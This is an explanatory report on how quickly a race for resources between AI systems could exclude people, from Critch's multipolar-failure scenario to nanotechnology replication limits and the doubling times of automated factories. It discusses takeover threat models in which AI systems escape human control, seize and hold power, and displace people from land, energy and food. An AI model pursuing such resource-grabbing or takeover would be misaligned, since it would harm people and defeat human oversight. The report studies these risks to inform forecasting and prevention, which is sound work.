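# How fast a race for resources between AI systems could exclude people: days or years

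## What a race for resources between AI systems would involve

In a resource race, rival AI systems, or groups of them, each try to gain energy, materials, land and machines faster than the others. Researchers who worry about such a race mostly picture people being displaced as a side effect, because the contestants' industry would need the land, water and air that people live on, rather than machines hunting people down. In 2023, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano named conflict between powerful AI systems as the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover, in an exchange with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) beneath Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?* Estimates of how long the process would take range from days to decades, partly because people disagree about machines and factories and partly because they count from different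 starting points.

### The chain of events

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, described a detailed version of the scenario in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). "Multipolar" means that several powerful systems exist and none dominates. In the scenario, competing firms sell software that automates management. Companies that hold back from using it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry. Heavily automated companies in materials, real estate, construction and utilities form a small economy of their own, joined by manufacturers whose robots can build almost anything, given materials, a site and electricity. Within a few years, software and robots do all the work at most of these companies, and the network can run without outside input. People benefit for a time because goods are very cheap. But the companies aim at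 production, not human welfare, and by the time everybody sees the difference, their plants have strong defences and people depend on them for basic needs. Arable land, drinking water and atmospheric oxygen then run down until people cannot survive.

In different versions of Critch's scenario, either managers or engineers lose their jobs first, and banks either fall behind or automate themselves. The outcome is the same in each version because the pressure to produce does not depend on any particular company, and if one is shut down, its competitors keep running.

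For a race for resources between AI systems to exclude people, four things have to happen. AI systems must become able to run industry. There must be at least two such systems, or alliances of systems, with conflicting aims. Each must use its output to build more machines. Their combined demand for energy, land and materials must then grow until people go short.

A race for resources does not require open war. In the fastest of Critch's stories, three automated organisations agree to divide the Earth between them, and each builds as quickly as it can inside its own sector so as to be strong if war comes later. A head start matters because growth compounds. Damon Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that a two-year lead in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production. The factories in Critch's story multiply much faster. Each takes about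 six hours to assemble and produces five more a day, so their number grows a thousandfold in about four days. Critch offers no engineering case for this fictional rate and declines to take a position on how fast such growth could really be.

The whole chain depends on the premise that whoever directs the machines does not care what happens to most people. Either AI systems are no longer under human control, or a small number of people control them and are indifferent to everyone else. Binder describes how the second case could come about. Governments have always needed their citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, but a government with automated factories and weapons might no longer need them for either role. How likely the premise is and how it might be prevented are separate questions from speed. This report takes the premise as given and examines how quickly the machines could multiply and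 how much of that growth people could live alongside.

Whether people are excluded depends heavily on the premise of a race, because growth by itself excludes nobody. Binder thinks that within a decade or so of full automation, the machines driving that growth could give every person the living standards of a wealthy American. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, considers AI systems that have built a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. He estimates that leaving a gap for Earth's light would cost them about 4.5 parts in ten billion of their income. He argues that so small a cost is no reason to expect them to leave the gap, just as a man with $170 billion does not hand over $77 merely because he would never miss it. Christiano thinks even a faint regard for people might be enough for AI systems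 to accept the cost. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about what AI systems would value, which no study of factories can settle.

Exclusion means people losing access to the energy, land, food or livable climate they need, whether by price, by force or by environmental damage. The damage in Critch's stories is environmental. Price could do its work sooner, and more quietly. Binder expects that in the first years of a robot boom investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so that physical goods would become dearer before they became cheap. (He also thinks more people might find factory work during those years, so dearer goods would not at once mean deprivation.)

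Being able to trade might not be enough to keep people alive. Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade even when one of them is worse at making everything. But the law applies only if both parties continue to exist, and it doesn't guarantee that workers will earn enough to live on. Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, whose work was not always worth the cost of their hay after the car arrived. The same could happen to people if their land and energy were worth more to the machines' owners than anything people could make with them.

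### Three durations

"How fast" can mean how long AI takes to become capable enough, how long its industry then takes to grow, or how long it is before people run short of resources. A forecast of one is of rather little use for predicting the others.

The usual landmark for capability is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Binder defines as AI that can do the cognitive work people do, at a competitive cost. In her newsletter Planned Obsolescence (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, quotes two definitions that don't mention cost. OpenAI's requires systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, and Wikipedia's requires AI to match people across virtually all cognitive tasks. Cost matters a good deal for industry, because most engineers would keep their jobs if AI were more expensive than they are. Binder judged in August 2026 that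 existing systems are not close to AGI.

Superintelligence is a later stage than AGI, in which AI is far better than the best people at nearly all cognitive work. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, and people call it fast if it lasts days to months and gradual if it lasts years. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), that hundreds of millions of AGIs could fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. Progress this fast need not involve a sudden jump. Cotra and Piper argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a laboratory whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce a hundred-thousandfold, and might reach vastly superhuman systems in under a year.

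Factories would not automatically grow at that pace. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, explains that a company can run millions of copies of a powerful AI system once it has trained one, whereas building a million humanoid robots would still take years after the first perfect one. Forethought therefore expects physical industry to start growing later than machine intelligence, and to grow more slowly, at least at first. *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, discusses a prediction by Cotra that an AI civilisation would probably have molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft a year or two after it began improving itself. Epoch AI finds very rapid improvement in the AI systems quite plausible, but objects that almost nobody has worked out how hard the technologies would be to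 build. It could think of one public attempt with explicit assumptions about the AI, a study of solar power by Binder.

The time between industrial growth and deprivation is the least studied of the three. It could be close to zero if prices rise while the factories are still being built, or it could be long. In Critch's slow stories, people first grow richer and the land and water fail only much later, so living standards would give no sign of the problem for years.

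People could also lose control well before they lose resources. In Critch's account, they are shut out first from running the world and only later from living in it. Cotra finds it plausible that AI systems could take over and hold power securely while still relying on people for key physical tasks. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, is much more sceptical than Cotra about robots. But in their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* (2026), he says he thinks an AI could in theory make all the high-level decisions in a society whose workers wore cameras and earpieces, a decade or longer before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. He hopes people would not put up with it. If they did, the last good moment to change course might come years before the first shortage, and a slow build-up of factories would give less warning than it appears to.

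### The arithmetic of doubling

A stock of machines that builds more of itself grows exponentially: it becomes twice as large in a fixed period, then twice as large again. That period is the doubling time, and it gives the length of any expansion by one formula:

time = doubling time × log₂(final size ÷ starting size)

The base-2 logarithm of a growth factor is the number of doublings needed to reach it. Ten doublings multiply a stock by 1,024, so a thousandfold expansion takes about ten years if the stock doubles every year, ten weeks if it doubles every week, and ten days if it doubles every day.

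| Expansion | Doublings | At one a day | At one a week | At one a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | 3.3 | 3.3 days | 3.3 weeks | 3.3 years |
| Thousandfold | 10 | 10 days | 10 weeks | 10 years |
| Millionfold | 20 | 20 days | 20 weeks | 20 years |

Estimates of how quickly people could be excluded depend much more on how fast the machines double than on how much they must expand. If one person thinks a thousandfold expansion would leave people without a livable planet and another thinks it would take a millionfold, their estimates differ only by a factor of two, because those expansions take about 10 and 20 doublings. If they disagree about whether machines double daily or yearly, their estimates differ by a factor of 365. Much of the argument is therefore about how quickly a factory can build another factory.

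The starting size also depends on what one counts. Forethought puts the number of humanoid robots built so far at under 100,000. Ten doublings of that stock would give about 100 million, or roughly one robot for every eighty people. That would be a large industry, but it would not use up the world's farmland. Ten doublings of the world's energy supply would affect people far more. A small new sector can therefore grow very fast for years before it puts pressure on anyone outside it.

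The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, which is probably wrong. Forethought expects robots to become cheaper to make as more of them exist, so each doubling would eventually take less time than the one before. If the doubling time began at a year and halved after every third doubling, a thousandfold expansion would take a little under five and a half years instead of ten. Shortages of ore, power or chip factories would lengthen the doubling time.

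### Three positions and where they part

Yudkowsky is the best-known proponent of the view that implies AI systems could exclude people within days. In a passage that Johannes C. Mayer quotes in a forum comment, Yudkowsky describes an AI that gets people to build it nanofactories and then no longer needs human help. Machines that small might copy themselves in hours or days, as bacteria and insects do.

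Binder and Forethought take the middle position of months to years. They start from familiar kinds of factories with robots replacing the workers, and estimate that such an industry could double about once a year at first.

Lee expects robots to remain too fragile and costly for a long time. He gives less than a 10% chance that self-sufficient AI (AI with enough machines to maintain and expand itself without human labour) will exist within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not to exist within ten years.

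These three positions are less opposed than they look, because they measure time from different starting points. Yudkowsky's timeline starts once a very capable AI exists, the annual doubling starts once robots can do the physical work, and Lee's timeline started in 2026. Lee could be right that self-sufficient AI is fifty years off, and Binder could also be right that its industry would then double every year. In *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025), the forum writer Raemon guesses that most biological humans would die out ten to eighty years after a smooth takeoff among many fairly well-meaning AI systems, and calls the upper figure very unrealistic. That delay comes from the time it takes for the AI lineages that grab the most resources to outgrow the ones that hold back, and has little to do with slow factories.

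Even when their estimates are measured from the same starting point, these people disagree on four questions. The first is whether the doubling time is set by the machines themselves or by the mines, power plants and chip factories behind them. The second is how rivalry affects the doubling time. Competition could push every contestant to reinvest all it has, but the contest might also be short, as Soares expects, because a single AI gains a decisive advantage early. The third is how much industry the planet can hold before people lose energy, land or a tolerable climate, which is the final size in the formula. The fourth is how fast AI itself improves, which determines when the starting point arrives and whether better designs keep shortening the doubling time after that.

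## The case for days: small machines that copy themselves quickly

People who think AI systems could exclude humanity within days picture a superintelligence designing machines the size of bacteria that would run on sunlight and common materials and copy themselves. It could then expand without relying on human industry, such as steelworks. This is usually called nanotechnology, because the machines' working parts would measure nanometres (billionths of a metre).

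### Thinking fast and building small

The most complete short statement of the argument is *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to AI risk. MIRI wrote it independently of Yudkowsky and Soares's book of that year, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem* describes a superintelligence as, at least, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed and make two hundred years of scientific progress each week.

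MIRI then concedes that technology would not advance ten thousand times faster, because designs need testing, which takes time, just as a car that went a hundred times faster would not get the grocery shopping done a hundred times sooner. But it thinks careful planners can manage with few tests. Programmers at Google try several designs in a day because each attempt takes little time or money. The designers of space probes run simulations and plan for a long time, because each real test is slow and expensive. To a mind that thinks fast enough, every test would be slow, so it could plan everything as carefully as a space probe. It would also have reason to prefer very small machinery, which can run experiments and build things orders of magnitude faster than human-scale machinery.

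MIRI also thinks it takes fewer doublings than people expect to get from a machine that nobody can detect to machines that are everywhere. A bacterium weighs about 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. Growing from that to a billion tonnes takes 90 doublings, which is under four days at one doubling an hour but three months at one a day. So even machines that doubled every day would not exclude people within days if they started from a single machine that small. MIRI itself thinks that an AI building self-copying machinery at an exponential pace could make the Earth uninhabitable within a few months, through the heat and waste from its engineering projects, but it gives no calculation for that figure.

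### Why small things copy faster

Small machines have two physical advantages. The first is that their parts travel shorter distances. A mechanical arm can move at about the same speed whatever its size, so an arm a million times smaller finishes its stroke in a millionth of the time. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised the idea of nanotechnology in the 1980s, concludes that a factory with parts this small would make a million times as much per kilogram of machinery. He made the claim in an exchange of letters with the chemist Richard Smalley, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Chemical & Engineering News* under the title *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

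The other advantage of small machines is that they have more surface area for their weight, as Forethought points out. Machines take in energy and raw material through their surfaces. A ball one micrometre across (a thousandth of a millimetre) has a million times as much surface area per kilogram as a ball of the same material one metre across.

Smaller living things tend to multiply faster. The fastest bacteria copy themselves in 15 to 20 minutes, according to Robert Freitas's *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). ("Ecophagy" is his word for self-copying machines consuming the living environment.) Fruit flies take about seven days to grow from egg to adult at 29°C, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. In ideal conditions, a pair could therefore become about 200 adults in eight days, doubling in number every day or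 slightly longer. Rats take about six weeks to double.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, plotted copying time against mass for 126 species and nine machines, some real and some only proposed. The points cluster around one line:

copying time in seconds ≈ 17,800,000 × (mass in kilograms)^¼

This gives about seven months for a one-kilogram animal, six and a half days for a one-milligram fly, and a little under an hour for a bacterium. Because of the fourth root, a living thing has to be ten thousand times lighter to copy itself ten times faster. For machines of a given design, Freitas and Merkle expect a thousandfold reduction in mass to be enough for the same speedup.

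| What copies itself | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest bacteria | 15–20 minutes | Freitas |
| Fruit flies | about a day | Forethought |
| Rats | about 6 weeks | Forethought |
| Lackner and Wendt's "auxon" machines, about 20 kg (proposed) | about 5 months | Freitas and Merkle |
| NASA's lunar factory, 100 tonnes (proposed) | 1 year | Freitas and Merkle |
| Freitas's space probe, 443 tonnes (proposed) | 54 years | Freitas and Merkle |

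The times for flies and rats are for a whole population to double, and the others are for one unit to make a copy.

Freitas and Merkle conclude that machines a metre across or larger would need months or years to copy themselves unless they used nanoscale manufacturing. For a molecular manufacturing system, Drexler has calculated that making its own mass could take about 1,000 seconds. Twenty doublings at that rate, enough for a millionfold expansion, take about five and a half hours. (Freitas and Merkle give two and a half days, which looks like a slip of a factor of ten.)

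In Forethought's study, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use the animals to estimate how fast an automated industry could ever grow. They exclude bacteria as perhaps too simple to build complicated machines. They take days or weeks as the upper limit on speed because flies and rats have brains and can behave in complicated ways. They admit that the analogy is loose, since a computer chip can run any program written in the right code, but nobody can write a program for a fly.

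They also reach a similar answer without biology, by starting from their one-year doubling time and shortening it as robots become cheaper. They estimate that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power a billion times as many humanoid robots as people have built so far. By the time there were that many, the doubling time would have fallen to a few days if costs fell slowly, a few hours on their middle assumption, and less than a second if costs fell at the fastest rate they consider. No machine could build a robot in a second, so the extrapolation clearly becomes unreliable before doubling times get that short, but it is hard to say how much earlier. It also leaves out the factories and infrastructure that the robots would depend on.

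### How sunlight limits copying

A machine cannot copy itself faster than it can collect the energy to build the copy. The shortest possible copying time is therefore the energy needed to build one machine divided by the power one machine collects.

Freitas's figures can be used to estimate how quickly a tiny solar-powered machine could copy itself. A solid ball with a radius of one micrometre and twice the density of water weighs about 8.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ kilograms. If building a kilogram of such machinery takes 100 megajoules, building one ball takes 8.4 × 10⁻⁷ joules. If usable sunlight arrives at 100 watts per square metre, half of the ball's lit face is sensitive to light, and the ball converts 10% of what it catches, it collects about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹ watts. At that rate, it needs 53,000 seconds, or about 15 hours, to collect the energy for one copy. With eight useful hours of light a day, it could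 copy itself about every two days. In the strongest sunlight that Freitas considers, the 15 hours fall to three or four.

The copying time is proportional to the radius, so a solid ball a metre across would need more than 800 years. Large solar machines avoid such long copying times by being flat, because the time needed depends on how much mass has to be built for each square metre of collector.

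The copying time is also proportional to the energy needed per kilogram, which nobody knows for machines of this kind. The 100 megajoules is Drexler's estimate for methods that make no special effort to save energy. He thinks 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory, which would make copying a thousand times faster. Freitas doubts that early machines would do much better than plants, which after aeons of evolution still take in about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix. A first machine might need far more energy. Freitas and Merkle designed an assembler, a machine that builds things molecule by molecule, and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* puts its needs at 3,800 to 15,000 megajoules per kilogram. A ball that inefficient, running on the sunlight in the example, would take between three and thirteen weeks of unbroken light to copy itself and so would lose most of the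 advantage of being small.

Copying can also slow when a machine needs an element that is scarce in its surroundings, because it takes longer to gather enough. Freitas estimates that a shortage of sulphur could make early designs copy up to 41 times more slowly, although better designs might need less of it.

Exponential growth powered by sunlight also ends, because the machines eventually shade one another. Freitas considers airborne machines about half a micrometre across that copy themselves every 46 minutes. Starting from one machine, the population would intercept all the sunlight reaching Earth after about two days if it could spread around the planet instantly. After that, it would add the same tonnage every hour instead of doubling. Spreading from one place at the speed of the wind would take about a month, or less from several places. The two-day estimate is probably the best quantitative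 support for the claim that people could be excluded in days, but it assumes a machine that can copy itself in under an hour and find everything it needs in the air.

Damon Binder's *The AI industrial explosion part 4* examines how fast a whole power system could copy itself. The central quantity is the energy payback time, the time a power system needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. Binder assumes plenty of robot labour and decades of engineering progress, but at first no nanotechnology. His solar panel is a thin plastic film that has to last only one year, compared with twenty-five for today's panels. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, takes about four megajoules to make and delivers 40 watts averaged over day and night, so it generates the energy used to make it in a little over a day.

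But an economy also needs power at night and away from the panels. With batteries and a thousand kilometres of transmission line, the payback time rises to about ten days. Once Binder adds the factories that make all this and the time to build them, the shortest doubling time is nine to twenty-three days, depending on the design. Binder thinks the whole economy might take longer to double, because robots and computer chips need much longer supply chains than solar panels.

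More intelligence would not help much with this limit. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for turning ore into metal, and the best iron and aluminium plants already use no more than about twice that. If every process in Binder's system reached its minimum, the payback time would fall by a factor of three or four.

Binder expects a nanotechnological economy to double in weeks if it needs batteries and power lines, because these would still have to store and carry the energy even if tiny machines made them. If the economy could do everything on the spot, only the thickness of the panels would limit its growth rate, and he cannot rule out a doubling time of several days. Freitas gets a doubling time of hours because his machines do nothing except copy themselves.

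### How waste heat limits copying

Machines that get their energy from fuel face a different limit. All the energy they use ends up as heat, and the Earth can only shed more heat by becoming hotter. In *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (1999), Freitas used the planet's heat balance to calculate a limit on the total mass of active small machines. In the later paper, he works out how it limits the speed of copying for machines that use living matter as both fuel and building material.

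Suppose the machines could copy themselves every 100 seconds. Starting from one, their number would double about 95 times in under three hours. By then they would weigh 50 million tonnes, about 0.001% of all living matter, and their heat would have raised the Earth's average temperature to 27°C. To keep the temperature from rising further, the machines could release only a fixed amount of heat per second, so each doubling would take about twice as long as the one before. The remaining 17 doublings, which would use up all living matter, would take about seven months. Holding the warming to about 4°C would lengthen the process to about 20 months.

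Seven months is close to MIRI's "few months", and heat sets the limit in both cases. But Freitas limits the temperature because his machines feed on organic matter, which boils or burns if it gets too hot. Machines that did not need organic matter could go faster, and people would be no safer. The heat limit also matters much less for solar-powered machines. They mostly use light that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they run out of area before they overheat the planet.

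### From copying to industry

Bacteria show that matter can copy itself in minutes, but not that anyone, however intelligent, could design a new replicator quickly, or that the replicator could make anything other than copies of itself. The fastest microscopic algae double every couple of hours, but Binder points out that they cannot generate electricity, hold up a large structure or move energy over long distances. He concludes that nothing like algae could power an economy.

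Freitas and Merkle add that copying time depends on much more than size. A simple robot built from LEGO copies itself remarkably fast for its weight. A machine takes longer if it has many parts or has to make them from raw material. Their own assembler would copy itself at least a thousand times more slowly than a living thing of the same mass. They still think it possible, even likely, that nanotechnology could eventually be 10 to 100 times more efficient than biology of the same size, though it would use more power.

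A similar reservation applies to Binder's limits. Moorhouse (2026), *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, is an interview with Binder. The person who posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but provide very little evidence of how likely it is.

Still, replicators could deprive people of food without building an industry. In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, which Freitas quotes, Drexler warned that artificial plants with leaves no more efficient than solar cells could crowd out real plants and leave nothing edible. People could therefore starve even if Binder is right that algae make a poor economy. But AI systems racing each other for resources would gain nothing from artificial plants that only make more of themselves. To get something they can use, such as computers, they would need replicators that can also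 take instructions and build other things, which are much harder to design.

### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

Drexler and Smalley argued about whether such machines are possible. Smalley had won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry and was enthusiastic about nanoscale research. He originally objected that an assembler would need tiny fingers to hold every atom involved in a reaction, and that the fingers would be too fat to fit and too sticky to let go of the atoms.

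Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. He argued that enzymes and ribosomes, molecular machines inside cells, build molecules without holding each atom, and that an assembler would likewise only have to bring the right molecules together in the right position.

Smalley accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but he pointed out that they need water. Living things cannot make steel, copper, aluminium or silicon crystals, which modern technology depends on. Assemblers that work in water would have the same limits, and for assemblers that don't, Drexler needed to explain a kind of chemistry that chemists had failed to find for centuries.

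Drexler answered that conveyors and positioning devices in his factories would bring molecules together, as solvents and random motion do in ordinary chemistry. The factories would contain no living cells or roaming swarms of robots. Holding molecules in the right position would prevent most unwanted reactions, and he expected millions of reliable steps per second with well-chosen ingredients.

Smalley was not persuaded. He agreed that pushing two molecules together would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He thought such a process could reliably make very few products, and that doing better would require a tool much like an enzyme, which would need a liquid to work in.

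Drexler probably won the argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a design Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's question about chemistry was better. Drexler answered it with theory and computer modelling, but two letters could not settle how many useful reactions would work. The New Atlantis (2004) judged soon afterwards that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's version of nanotechnology. That is some evidence that assemblers are possible, but very little evidence about how long they would take to develop.

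Drexler was cautious on that point, writing that nanofactories would require "a multistage systems engineering effort". Researchers would begin with molecules that assemble themselves in solution, use them to gain limited control over where reactions happen, and then use that control to build systems with greater control. Freitas, who took the danger seriously and calculated it, also expected that machines able to consume the biosphere could emerge only after long, deliberate work and were very unlikely to arise by accident.

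### How many experiments it would take

The case for days therefore depends on how much a superintelligence could shorten that effort. Forethought expects nanotechnology to come at the end of an industrial explosion, after robot factories have become common, but says AI might develop it sooner. MIRI's argument holds only if AI develops nanotechnology early, without building robot factories first.

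*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes limits on how fast even a large number of AI researchers could make progress. Some experiments have to be done in sequence, and others, such as drug trials, cannot go much faster than they do now. Laboratories and pilot plants also take time to build, so each researcher added to the same equipment contributes less than the last.

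They nevertheless think that once AI matches human researchers, a century's worth of technological progress would more likely than not happen within a decade, and they do not rule out much faster progress. AI systems could reanalyse existing data and replace some physical tests with simulations. Where equipment was scarce, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most informative experiment.

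That is still far less than MIRI's two hundred years in a week. MacAskill and Moorhouse also try a more conservative model, in which researchers first do the work that can run in parallel, then wait for experiments that have to run in sequence. In that model, ten million times as much research effort makes technology advance only about thirteen times faster, so a week would bring about three months of progress. The model describes the whole economy, and a single technology that received most of the attention could advance faster than the average. Even so, the model shows that MIRI's figure depends heavily on researchers not having to wait for experiments.

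MIRI replies that a superintelligence would choose a route with little waiting, by needing fewer tests and by using small machinery that makes each test quick. But small machinery can speed up tests only once it exists, and the experiments needed to build the first of it would have to be done in existing laboratories. A hundred rounds of experiments lasting a day each would take a hundred days, however fast the AI could think between them. A superintelligence might need only five rounds if it could calculate most of the answers in advance from the known physical laws that chemistry follows. Nobody knows how far calculation can replace experiment in this kind of chemistry, and Smalley and Drexler were already disagreeing about that in 2003.

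## The case for months to years: automated factories that build more factories

Machines do not have to be microscopic to multiply quickly. In 2023 Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued that growth could far exceed what economists normally forecast, because machines could build more machines once they no longer needed people to run them. Davidson and Hadshar roughly estimated the speed in 2025, and Binder did so more carefully in 2026. All three arrived at about one doubling a year with existing production methods.

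Their reasoning starts from the fact that labor limits how fast factories can multiply now. Anyone who builds a second car factory also has to find a second workforce, because factories can't make workers. Binder thinks this is why Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing worn-out equipment. If robots could staff the factories and the factories could make robots, nearly all output could go into further growth.

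### AI managers and human workers

Davidson and Hadshar expect physical output to jump before there are many robots, because AI could direct human workers better than people do. Workers would wear phones or other sensors through which an AI could see and hear everything on the factory floor. It could then tell each person what to do next, find wasted steps and coordinate large numbers of people on complicated projects. This needs no advances in robotics, so it could begin as soon as AI was capable enough. Forethought estimates that AI direction could increase physical output tenfold within a few years.

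The tenfold figure comes from multiplying three rough numbers. Within a single firm, the best workers produce perhaps 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so good instructions might double output per worker. The best firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. If AI took over office work, former office workers could double the manual workforce. The product is twelve, which Davidson and Hadshar round to ten.

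The multiplication works only if machines and materials keep up with the workers. A reader of the post pointed out that metal and chemical plants mostly run day and night already, and that better instructions would not raise their output much. The reader doubted that industry could make ten times as much of the same goods, but thought it might produce ten times the value by switching to products that need less material, such as robots instead of cars.

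Binder's figures also suggest that better management would bring much less than a factor of three. He finds that an American plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50% more out of the same inputs than the average plant. He credits AI with closing only about a third of the gap, because the rest comes from things like location, pricing and measurement errors.

The tenfold figure could also be too low. David Manheim, whose comments a reader passed on to Forethought, objected that it is based on a normal distribution of worker productivity. He thinks it is more realistic that a few workers are many times better than the average, in which case bringing everyone up to their level would gain much more. Another reader asked why an AI-run company could not hire low-paid workers in India and make them as productive as workers anywhere. One of the authors agreed that the estimate fits the United States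 better than poorer countries, but was unsure that instructions alone could make workers as productive as the best.

If AI managers only doubled output instead of raising it tenfold, automated industry would take only a little over two years longer to reach the same size, assuming it doubled once a year. A tenfold increase is 3.3 doublings, so it would have 2.3 left to make up. This stage would not by itself exclude people, because the AI systems would still need them for manual work, and wages for that work might even rise.

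### How long factories and robots take to earn back their cost

Growth can go much further only if machines replace the workers. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a large group of factories that can together make everything they contain, with some machines making parts for others, rather than a single robot that builds a copy of itself. Many of the robots would look like people at first, because existing equipment suits human bodies. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, so annual doubling would be a large change.

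Davidson and Hadshar's preferred estimate compares what American factories produce in a year with what the factories are worth. In 2022, US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value (its sales minus the materials and services it bought) using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If the factories made only more factories, they would reproduce their own value in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar print "billions" instead of "trillions", which must be a slip, because Binder's technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), uses data from the same agency, the Bureau of Economic Analysis, and puts all private plant and equipment in the country at about $27 trillion.

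Davidson and Hadshar then adjust this figure. Complicated factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling time slightly. Human labour makes up very roughly half the cost of producing equipment, and robots would also cost something, but Davidson and Hadshar expect automated factories to more than make up for this by running at night. The biggest adjustment is for better management by AI, which might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their final estimate is a doubling time of about a year or less.

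The two-year starting point is only a rough doubling time, because new factories would start producing before the old ones had earned back their cost. With this compounding, a stock that makes 48% of its own value each year doubles in about 17 months, or 22 months if a tenth of it wears out each year. A more serious problem is that value added leaves out the steel, chemicals and electricity that factories buy. Manufacturing includes the steelworks but not the mines and power stations, which would also have to double.

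Their other estimate is how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American labourer earns about $40,000 a year. A robot working day and night could work three times as many hours, and might do twice as much per hour if an AI controlled it as well as the most productive workers control their own bodies. Its work would then be worth $240,000 a year. If the robot cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

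Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short a doubling time. A robot's price today includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it, because the owner spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, each year's production would have to pay for a whole new set of factories, which would make that part of the price ten times higher. Factories also take one to two years to build. Doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building factories in weeks, which would be extremely expensive and might be impossible without much better technology.

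Neither problem is severe if doubling takes two years. A robot would earn $480,000 in that time. Even if its whole $100,000 price were factory costs, paying them off over two years instead of ten would raise them to $500,000, so the robot would nearly pay for itself. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen their estimate to between one and two years. They then shorten it to a year or less, because perhaps half of a robot's current cost pays for human thinking, such as design and management, which AI could do cheaply.

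They trust this method less than the other, and I think its weakness is that it values robots' work at human wages.

A robot's work is worth $240,000 a year only while the alternative is to pay a person to do it. Once robots outnumbered workers, the price of manual labour would fall towards the cost of running a robot, so the payback time in dollars would be a poor guide to how fast robots could multiply.

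Davidson and Hadshar put the first doublings at about a year in the main text of Forethought's study, but end its appendix with "a few years". They point out that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years. But those industries grew by drawing workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which a whole economy cannot do.

### The maximum growth rate

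Binder's method does count the mines and power stations. He uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore used to make aluminium and the aluminium used to make aircraft. The economist Wassily Leontief developed them in the 1930s. In 1945 he used them to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and was right to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables describe 402 industries in 2017. Binder combines them with records of the buildings and equipment each industry owns and how quickly these wear out.

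John von Neumann, the mathematician, showed how to calculate an economy's maximum growth rate, which is the fastest rate at which it can grow if it reinvests all output beyond its own upkeep. When every industry grows at that rate, a simplified version of the balance is:

x = Ax + (g + d)Bx

- x is the list of amounts that the industries produce in a year.
- A is the table of goods that each industry uses up per unit of output, so Ax is everything that production uses up in a year.
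- B is the table of equipment and buildings that each industry needs in order to produce one unit a year, so Bx is the economy's whole stock of them.
- g is the growth rate per year.
- d is the share of the stock that wears out each year.

In words, everything the economy makes goes into other products, replaces worn-out equipment or adds new equipment, and consumers get nothing. In an economy whose industries all depend on one another, only one value of g lets every industry produce a positive amount. (Binder gives each kind of equipment its own rate of wear instead of a single d, because vehicles wear out faster than buildings.)

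A toy economy makes only materials and machines. Making a unit of materials uses up 0.2 units of materials. Making a machine uses up 0.4 units of materials and 0.1 of a machine, in the form of tools and spare parts. It takes 1.0 machines to produce one unit of materials a year, and 0.6 machines to produce one machine a year. A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose the economy makes 100 machines a year. That takes 50 units of materials, of which 40 go into the machines and 10 go into making the materials. The economy needs 50 machines to make materials and 60 to make machines, or 110 in all. Of the 100 new machines, 10 become tools and parts and 11 replace worn-out machines. The other 79 add to the stock of 110, so the growth rate g is about 0.72 a year. With continuous compounding, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (about 0.69) divided by g, or just under a year.

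If materials took twice as many machines to produce, perhaps because the best ore had run out, g would fall to 0.46 and the doubling time would rise to a year and a half. The machine industry would be as efficient as before, but more of its output would have to go to the mines.

### How fast the American economy could copy itself

Binder does the same calculation for the real economy and adds one complication at a time. The table converts the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion* into doubling times in months. Each row includes the complications from the rows above it.

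| What Binder includes | Plants run as they do now | Emergency running | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
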